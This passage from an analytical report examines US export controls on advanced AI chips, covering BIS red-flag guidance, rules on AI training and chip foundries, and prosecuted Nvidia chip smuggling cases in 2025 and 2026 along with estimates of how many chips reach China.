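One objection to published red flags is that evaders can read them too. A diverter who learns that lacking a website looks suspicious can put up a site in an afternoon. If diverters learn to show a sign only as often as honest firms do, its likelihood ratio falls to one and it becomes useless. The buyers in the MKS case plainly tried to avoid suspicion. Besides splitting the order, Cheng divided the goods into smaller cartons and sent them to different addresses in Iran, and he and his partner used a code name for the transducers.

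But hiding the signs can be expensive and risky. Legitimate customers paid about $1,000 to $1,200 for a transducer, while Cheng's buyers paid around $1,800, partly because so many people were taking a cut. Cheng counted six or seven people who knew about the scheme, and any of them could have talked, as somebody did in Karni's case. Sellers do best to focus on signs that are hard to fake, such as a data centre's power supply. BIS can also keep some of its information from evaders, as it does when it names a suspicious party in a private letter to an exporter.

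A more troubling objection is that sellers may not want to look for red flags. A salesperson who asks an awkward question may lose a commission, and the company may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't ask. In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. While it waited for licences, the company risked losing more than $1 billion a year in revenue if SMIC turned to foreign suppliers, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. BIS later penalised the company. A seller with only a vague suspicion has the same financial incentive to go ahead, and can more easily excuse doing so, because it hasn't received the explicit notice that Applied Materials had.

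The usual reply is that BIS punishes self-blinding more severely, but this deters a company only if it thinks BIS is reasonably likely to find out. Suppose a sale earns a profit of 30 per cent of its value and the fine would be twice its value. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 15 per cent. Prison sentences and damage to the company's name add to the deterrent. Companies can also change who makes the decision. The vacuum-equipment manufacturer in the Institute for Science and International Security case study gave its export control office the power to review enquiries. Such an office is more likely to ask questions if its staff do not earn commission, but it would not have helped much at MKS, where the sales office was deceiving headquarters.

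Other sellers may be too cautious. In the invented example, a distributor that refused everyone with a single red flag would turn away about twelve honest customers for every diverter. Many of them would be young companies or buyers in countries known for transshipment. We can't easily measure how often sellers refuse honest customers, because they don't have to give a reason for declining an order.

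The Bureau of Industry and Security does not call for such refusals, since a good explanation resolves a red flag. But asking takes time, and a distributor that stands to make only a few hundred dollars may refuse the sale instead. Some honest customers may also be unable to answer. A lawyer told Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, that exporters could until recently require Chinese distributors to name their end users. He said exporters can no longer count on this because Beijing has instructed Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions. A Chinese distributor that refuses to name its customer may now be hiding a military buyer or just following its government's instructions.

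A seller that can't tell whether a flagged order is legitimate can apply for a licence instead of refusing the sale, and let officials with access to intelligence decide.

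## Can a clause triggered by weapons use reach AI training?

A chip seller can check a customer's address, owners and power supply and still not know how the models the customer trains will be used. In a statement on AI training on 13 May 2025, BIS applied the older clauses on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence to this problem.

The statement mattered most for data centres outside China. Advanced chips already needed a licence to go to China or to a company with a Chinese parent. But BIS had just announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so an American company could send the same chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The data centre could then use them to train a model for a laboratory in Beijing.

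### Two kinds of knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed three activities that "may trigger a license requirement":

- supplying advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that the supplier knows will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, which includes a change of end use or end user, while knowing that the new user will train models for such parties
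- support, or any other work, by a US person who knows that it will serve such training or "may assist" it

BIS says the listed activities may require a licence when there is knowledge that the model is for a weapons or military-intelligence end use or end user. Read literally, this condition requires the supplier to know both whom the training is for and what the model is for. A cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur can usually learn the customer's nationality from the contract, but it will seldom learn that the model is for a spy agency.

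Lawyers disagree about whether knowing where a customer is headquartered could be enough to trigger the clauses. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) treats knowledge of a weapons or intelligence use as a condition of the restriction on exports and transfers. It omits that condition for US persons and describes the restriction on them as covering support for any training on behalf of Chinese parties. Hughes Hubbard read BIS's whole statement more broadly. BIS had written that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons and intelligence uses in China, and the firm concluded that this would trigger the clauses because knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. It expected BIS to bring cases on that theory.

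BIS's own wording is partly to blame. The condition refers to a model that "will be used" for weapons or intelligence, but the due-diligence advice BIS published with the statement refers to training that "may support" such uses, a phrase that could cover almost any large language model.

The narrower reading fits the regulations better. The statement is only guidance, and the clauses it is based on still refer to weapons and military intelligence. For example, under the rule on US persons, a service needs a licence if it may assist one of those uses, whereas BIS's statement refers to assisting the training. In November 2026 BIS also issued a separate control for data centres with no weapons condition, which it would hardly have needed if the old clauses already covered all training for Chinese companies. The question is still not settled, however, and Morrison Foerster note that in the November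 rule BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that had given Chinese companies remote access.

The broad reading also depends on treating a potential use as a probable one. If 5 in every 100 Chinese companies that rent chips for training later supply military intelligence, a provider that knows only that its customer is Chinese faces a 5 per cent chance of a forbidden use. Nobody in the 2004 debate would have called that a high probability. For a leading developer that lets anyone download its models, the chance that some intelligence unit will eventually use one may be close to 100 per cent. But Chinese intelligence officers can download American models too, so by this reasoning the clause would also cover developers with no connection to Chinese intelligence.

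A foreign cloud provider may prefer not to test whether a weapons-use clause covers AI training. BIS warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or intelligence uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

### Why the weapons trigger is hard to meet

Karni's order for 200 spark gaps looked suspicious because a hospital needs five or six. An order for AI chips rarely gives the seller such a clue. The same H200 chips can train a homework tutor or a system that picks targets, and a company training either may want thousands of them.

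The training run may not reveal much either. General models are trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text and code. A cloud provider normally can't inspect that data, and if it could, it would find much the same material as at any other laboratory. A narrower model can reveal more. If a customer trains only on satellite photographs of warships, the provider has good reason to ask why.

A general model may also have no military user until long after it is trained. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed three years of Chinese military procurement documents. It found requests to deploy commercial language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, many of them trained on American-designed chips. The catch-all clauses depend on what the chip seller knew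 at the time of export, and in such a case the seller dealt with a commercial laboratory, perhaps years before an army unit asked a contractor to install the model.

The trigger is easier to meet when the customer is a military intelligence body, because section 744.22 covers forbidden users as well as forbidden uses. The seller then has to identify the customer, as in the Cadence case, but doesn't have to predict how a model will be used.

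### Chinese military demand for AI chips

Plenty of public evidence shows that the Chinese military wants these chips. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name specific AI chips. The records concern Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the A800 and H800 versions it made for China. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traced a network of 374 organisations that included military units, defence universities, shell companies and commercial intermediaries.

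Universities are an important channel for restricted chips. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, which made them harder for US officials to notice. Military and defence-linked universities have also tried to buy or rent H200s, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026).

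For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024 to learn how it wants to use AI. The requests covered areas such as command, surveillance and targeting.

Nvidia has replied that the quantities are tiny. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo pointed out, in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips*, that an advanced AI system usually uses at least 100,000 chips. This is a fair point about training, since the 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven eight-chip servers, far too few to train a leading model. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips* relays a Business Insider report on military tenders, including one for as few as eight Nvidia H20 chips to run DeepSeek's R1. Public records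 may also miss secret purchases.

The more serious limitation is that a seller can learn little from these records about customers who aren't in them. A tender shows that a particular institution wanted chips, though not always that it received them. It doesn't show what share of Chinese chip buyers work for the military. The 540 records that name a chip are about 14 per cent of WireScreen's sample, but WireScreen set out to study military and government purchases, so a seller can't use that figure to estimate how likely a games company in Hangzhou is to supply the army.

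The evidence about intermediaries is more useful. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that around a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had sought to supply organisations on the Entity List or affiliated with the military. If a distributor has bid for an army contract, its supplier has a strong reason to ask where the next order is going. The bid doesn't show that the next order is for the army, since the distributor may also sell to banks and hospitals.

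Together, the records support limiting how many chips reach China more strongly than they support suspecting any one buyer. If the Chinese military takes its models from commercial laboratories, a government that wants to slow the military down has to restrict those laboratories too, and a clause triggered by weapons use is poorly suited to that.

### Performance, supercomputers and headquarters

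Since October 2022, BIS has mostly relied on facts that are easier to establish than end use. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send an H200 to China because of the chip's performance and destination, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

Section 744.23, which BIS introduced at the same time, requires a licence for certain chips, computers and components that the exporter knows are for developing, making, operating or maintaining a supercomputer in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule still depends on what the exporter knows, but it applies whether the supercomputer will forecast the weather or simulate nuclear explosions.

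The EAR define a supercomputer in section 772.1 as a system that can theoretically perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H200s reach the 64-bit threshold. By this definition, many commercial AI clusters are supercomputers. H200s already need a licence for China, so the clause adds more for the ordinary processors and other parts around them, some of which the exporter could otherwise ship without one.

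A supercomputer is harder to hide than its intended use, because the machine needs a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of matching parts. But the seller of one small batch of processors may not know that they will end up in a supercomputer.

Another part of section 744.23 covers items for factories that make advanced chips. The size of a memory cell should be easier to establish than the purpose of Iran's detonators, which courts struggled with, but regulators can still set the wrong limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally defined advanced memory chips by the industry label "18 nanometre half-pitch". In December 2024 it replaced the label with measurements, including a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres. It had taken the measurements from an industry roadmap based on a theoretical model, but real chips of that generation had larger cells,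 so some of the factories BIS meant to cover fell outside the definition. BIS said it raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometres in January 2025.

BIS's other substitute for knowing about weapons use is the location of the customer's headquarters. The main argument for it is that a parent company can direct its subsidiaries wherever they are. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar goes further. He argues that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to China's national security laws, so it should never get chips that its parent isn't allowed to buy. This argument is about what Beijing could demand, and it applies equally to a Chinese supermarket chain and a Chinese missile maker. That is why a headquarters test is simple to apply and covers so many civilian companies.

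### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

These tests all depend on someone telling the truth about the chip or the customer. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, got around them at the manufacturing stage in 2023 and 2024.

In 2020, the United States largely cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chip maker, could not knowingly make AI processors for it without a licence. But TSMC made dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if the designs were its own and diverted them to Huawei. Huawei obtained millions of dies this way.

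In October 2024, TechInsights, a chip-analysis company, found that TSMC had made a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors. TSMC cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. It may face a $1 billion penalty, about twice the reported value of the wafers.

A catch-all clause on weapons would have helped little here. TSMC was making dies for what it took to be a commercial designer, and BIS would have had to connect each die to a weapon or an intelligence agency through two other companies. The performance rules did cover the dies, but to apply them TSMC had to know how powerful the finished processors would be, and it got that information from Sophgo.

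BIS identified several weaknesses in its existing rules. A chip could exceed the performance limits with fewer than the 50 billion transistors that raise flag 19. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts prevented foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and even a foundry with the file could struggle to work out the chip's performance.

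### A presumption instead of a red flag

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof for advanced logic chips by creating a presumption, which foundries and packagers now apply. It covers any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. BIS chose this criterion because a foundry always knows which process it is using, whatever the customer has told it.

BIS accepted approved chip designers and, temporarily, "authorized" ones, which were based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and had agreed to give the foundry information for BIS. For other designers' chips, the foundry could rely on the 30-billion-transistor limit if it packaged the chip itself outside D:5 countries and Macau, or if an approved packaging company attested to the transistor count. BIS planned to raise the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion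 in 2029.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. BIS excluded companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau because it thought they might come under heavy pressure to mislead foundries. Chinese designers of phone chips could still use the transistor count. BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year.

The law still had a gap, however, because the presumption settled how a foundry should classify a chip, but whether the chip needed a licence depended on its destination. For many countries, the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. If a designer in Singapore were secretly a front for Huawei, sending it advanced dies would break the rules on Chinese companies, but the foundry might not find out about the connection. Under a worldwide licence requirement,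 the foundry would have needed a licence, or a valid reason for not needing one, even if it believed the designer was Singaporean.

In June 2026, senators from both parties, Jim Banks and Andy Kim, asked BIS to close the gap, as Nellis (2026) reports in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had accidentally removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule work. She added that BIS had published guidance that June that didn't mention the foundry rule but had a file name referring to it, and had then quietly changed the name. Moolenaar said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule, but he wanted BIS to confirm that they had to. He also asked whether BIS had found any diversion as a result of the confusion.

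### Phones, televisions and cars

In November 2026 BIS closed much of the gap by requiring licences for five more countries, and it made the presumption harder to overcome. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a designer can no longer rely on the transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is based in one of the five new countries or a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of this route. A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval, but a Chinese designer can't, so the Chinese designer's foundry needs a licence.

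TSMC responded at once by telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a licence, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers would generally have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also ordered closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Europe or the United States. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

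That suggests the old test left real AI chips in production. For example, a chip with a total processing performance of 1,600 and 270 square millimetres of logic is in the strictest category, but at 100 million transistors per square millimetre it has only 27 billion transistors, so a foundry could truthfully attest that the chip was under the limit. The chip would still need a licence for China, because the attestation only removes the presumption, but the foundry might not realise this unless it knew the chip's performance.

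The new rule is much easier to enforce because BIS needs to know only which process the foundry used and where the designer and its parent are based. It doesn't have to prove a military purpose or argue about a designer's performance figures. Of the facts it needs, only the companies' locations are easy to disguise, by setting up a company under somebody else's name. TSMC's extra checks on shareholders are meant to catch this.

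The halt hurts companies that have nothing to do with AI or the army. The 16-nanometre process is about ten years old, and the halt threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). But Sophgo alone passed along millions of dies, so missing even one front company can let a very large number of chips through.

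A lower transistor limit for chips that TSMC packages itself might have blocked most AI processors while sparing simple television and car chips. It would have been less useful for the largest phone processors, which have many billions of transistors. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. In the meantime, the effect on makers of harmless chips depends largely on how quickly BIS grants them licences. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which exporters called usual in 2004, could make a phone maker miss a product launch.

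## Did red flags catch the known AI chip smuggling schemes?

Red flags seem to have exposed few of the chip smuggling schemes that became public in 2025 and 2026. Where we know how investigators found a scheme, it was usually through a tip-off or a government check. In the largest case, prosecutors say that the seller's compliance staff became suspicious and stopped shipments, but that a co-founder helped restart them.

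Prosecutors didn't need the catch-all clauses for any of this, because the chips already required a licence for China.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Between October 2024 and May 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that both had pleaded not guilty.

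Hsu bought his chips from Lenovo. His first order, worth $10.8 million, was for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and flew them to Hong Kong via New York and Singapore. Lenovo calls this a standard domestic sale to a customer that lied about its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

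The seller could have seen some red flags. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". BIS's list of red flags has included customers with little business background since the 1990s. But BIS did not publish its eleven flags for AI chips until 13 May 2025, when the scheme was almost over.

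Other companies could see things that Lenovo couldn't. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. Hao Global's bank could see both payments, while Lenovo may have seen only the second. The courier on the first order knew that the boxes were going to Hong Kong but may not have known what was in them, because Hsu and others falsified the shipping papers.

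For the second order, Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. So Lenovo was given false information about the end user both times. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the question for a company like Lenovo was whether it should have done better due diligence. Written confirmation from the Thai company's data centre, which BIS now recommends, might have exposed the lie.

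BIS agents detained the first part of this order in Atlanta in February 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* cites court documents that describe the shipping information as "incorrect and misclassified". The network then changed its route. According to the charges, workers in warehouses around New York relabelled chips under Gong's direction, and others exported them as generic computer parts.

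In early May agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. When three lorries came to collect the goods, agents detained them permanently. Grunewald said the person who reported the scheme had done it "out of the goodness of their heart", and he pointed to a bill in Congress that would reward such people.

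### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Supermicro is not a defendant.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion is the total of Company-1's purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors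 have put a figure on the diversion only for those few weeks.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed that something was wrong and, as Company-1's orders grew, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its servers.

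The leases suggest that somebody had asked whether Company-1 could run the servers, which is the concern behind BIS's tenth red flag for AI chips. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At about 10 kilowatts each, that many servers would need about 21 megawatts before cooling, a load that is hard to fake in a working data centre. But the auditors inspected machines in a warehouse, where prosecutors say the conspirators had substituted non-working replicas for servers already in China.

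Servers sitting in a warehouse should have been enough to raise suspicion. A company that has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for an AI server loses money every week it stays in its box, and in 2025 many customers wanted to rent one. An auditor could also have chosen a few machines at random and asked to see them running, because a replica wouldn't run.

If the indictment is accurate, compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments but couldn't keep them stopped when Liaw, a board member, wanted the sale to go ahead. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) was therefore only partly right that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme. Liaw was at headquarters, whereas the MKS salespeople in Shanghai had to hide their customers from headquarters.

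An earlier review, carried out by a Supermicro director in 2024 after the company's auditor resigned, also examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone was evading export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the alleged scheme was already under way. If one in ten of the company's export deals had been part of a scheme, a random sample of 11 would have missed them all about 31 per cent of the time. Including a bad deal in the sample would have helped only if the reviewer checked more than the paperwork, since the false documents were meant to get through such reviews.

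The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection of Company-1's servers in December 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared replicas for that visit too, and that surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, October 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, while EconoTimes gives a later court date of 3 May. Chang is still at large. A second internal investigation found no evidence that Supermicro's current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company disciplined or dismissed several employees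 in sales, technical support and business development.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies as a front for the orders.

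### An estate agent, freight forwarders and Malaysia

The red flag was even plainer in the Florida case, where the company buying Nvidia chips was called Janford Realtor. According to Fortune (2025), the authorities said that Janford, which is based in Tampa, had never been involved in any property deals. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export chips to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the group sent 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement disrupted two later shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

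An estate agent ordering AI chips resembles BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers, and any honest seller would have asked why. But the alleged supplier, Brian Raymond, who ran an Alabama electronics company called Bitworks, is one of the four defendants. A red flag doesn't help if the seller is in on the scheme. Whoever sold the chips to Bitworks was more likely to be honest, but would have seen only an electronics company ordering chips.

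In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports by ALX Solutions, a small California company founded soon after the first chip controls. The Justice Department valued the exports at tens of millions of dollars and said that ALX had sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but had received its payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Suppliers, forwarders and banks could each have noticed part of this. According to the criminal complaint, a US export control officer in Singapore tried to verify one declared customer and found no such company at the address.

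In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that he is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026). EconoTimes notes that in a Los Angeles case the paperwork for these two destinations looked valid when the goods left, because neither required a licence at the time. A forwarder checking for a missing licence would have found nothing wrong. Both have required one since November 2026, although the exception for buyers headquartered in the United States means BIS still has to watch for front companies there.

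In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would end up with their servers. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, and that the authorities were not certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. The transactions were worth about $390 million. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

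Because the Singaporean authorities charged fraud, they did not have to enforce American export rules or prove that the servers had reached China. They only had to show that the buyers had lied to the sellers. The certificates that BIS recommends can therefore be useful even if a dishonest customer signs them, because the customer can be prosecuted for the false statement.

Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. If each held the usual eight chips, that is 592 chips.

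| Case | Value | Red flags | Who could see them | Did anyone inquire? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | At least $160m exported or attempted | Little business background; false description of goods | Lenovo for the first, carriers for the second | Hsu gave Lenovo false end users | Detention of a misdescribed shipment, then information about a warehouse |
| Supermicro | $2.5bn bought, at least $510m allegedly diverted | Fast-growing orders; doubtful data centre capacity | Compliance staff and auditors | Yes, with holds and audits | Not given in the March 2026 announcement |
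| Florida | $3.89m in payments | Chips did not fit an estate agent's business | The supplier, himself a defendant | Unclear | Unclear; agents disrupted two shipments |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | New company; forwarders as recipients; payments from third parties | Suppliers, forwarders and banks | A US officer checked a declared customer | Unclear, though the officer's check gave evidence |
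| Earthmade | About $300m | Route through transit countries | Suppliers and forwarders | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore | About $390m | Doubt about the true end user | Server makers, if they followed up after delivery | Buyers gave false assurances | Anonymous tip-off |

The flags in the table are easier to see in hindsight, because many honest companies are new and many honest shipments go to freight forwarders in Singapore. The estate agent and the missing data centre space were probably the rarest of these signs among honest customers, and Supermicro staff do seem to have acted on the missing space.

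Dennis adds up four of the American cases to get roughly $974 million. The total mixes different things, since the Gatekeeper figure includes chips that agents seized before they left the country, and the Florida figure is for payments. It gives a fair idea of what US prosecutors have found, but it doesn't measure how much has reached China.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because they relied heavily on press investigations of smugglers and resellers, and had to judge how much of the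 trade such reports miss.

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. It found servers with eight B200 chips selling there for around $489,000. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 chips, which would be about 65,000 over a full year at the same pace. That is less than half of Grunewald and Fist's median but well within their range. However, a count of known contracts is probably too low, and the three months right after Washington tightened the controls may not have been typical.

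The 2026 indictments provide another check on the smuggling estimates. Hsu paid Lenovo about $23,000 per chip, while the black-market servers came to about $61,000 per chip. At those prices, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 would have held between 8,000 and 22,000 chips. If the indictment is right, a single group moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the bottom of the think tank's range for all of 2024. That makes the lowest estimates hard to believe for 2025, but it does little to show whether the true figure is nearer 50,000 or 500,000.

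Nvidia has long been sceptical that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and noted that the company's newest systems are large and heavy. That same month, according to prosecutors, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers were on their way to China. In December 2025 Nvidia was still calling reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo.

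An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are huge, complicated systems and Nvidia doesn't support or repair restricted products. The lack of support is a real drawback for buyers, since a large training run needs thousands of chips working together and some will fail. But other companies can do the repairs. In July 2025, Reuters described about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that fixed restricted Nvidia chips.

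A stronger objection is that the quantities are small. The roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu wanted are about 5 per cent of the think tank's median, and the leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, agreed in The Wire China that schemes like this one are unlikely to supply enough chips for the largest clusters. But he said the chips may still go to research institutions or military users, which generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Smuggling could therefore matter a good deal to the military buyers that catch-all clauses are aimed at, even if it does little for the best Chinese AI laboratories.

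The incentive to smuggle also changes with the rules. BIS has been reviewing H200 sales to China case by case since January 2026, and a company that can buy a chip legally has little reason to pay a smuggler for it. But Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained restricted, and early in 2026 a US official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on them.

### What the prosecuted cases leave out

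As with the older smuggling cases, refused orders seldom reach court. The cases that reach court are those in which the seller missed the signs, took part in the scheme or was overruled, so they don't prove that red flags fail.

Court records could look the same whether red flags stop most smuggling attempts or none. Suppose smugglers try to buy chips from 100 sellers (the numbers are invented). If red flags lead 60 sellers to refuse and investigators later uncover five of the 40 completed sales, the public reads about five prosecutions, and red flags failed in all five cases. The public would also read about five failures if sellers never noticed anything and investigators uncovered five of 100 sales.

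Even in the first scenario, red flags achieve a little less than the 60 refusals suggest, because some of the refused buyers will try another seller. To measure the effect, officials would have to follow those buyers and find out how many gave up.

Schemes that nobody finds are also missing, and they probably differ from the ones in court. Gong allegedly gave his instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have reported him. A scheme with three careful members would be harder to find. Even Operation Gatekeeper left questions unanswered. Two consignments in the New Jersey warehouse had come from another vendor, in Massachusetts, and not from Hsu, and Heim asked how many more like them there were.

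Some transfers may never lead to charges because it is unclear whether they are illegal. A CBS News investigation found that several Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whoever sold the chips to those Chinese-owned companies would have recorded an ordinary domestic sale.

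Random inspections would show much more clearly how often AI servers are diverted and which red flags to look for. If BIS picked 200 deliveries at random and found the machines missing from ten, it could estimate that about 5 per cent of deliveries are diverted, with a likely range of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. It could then compare the ten with the other 190 to see which red flags the diverted orders had shown and how often legitimate orders showed them too. A seller would need these figures for the probability calculation in the example of the 1,000 customers. Ordinary inspections can't provide them, because officials visit the places they already suspect.

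### BIS's inspectors

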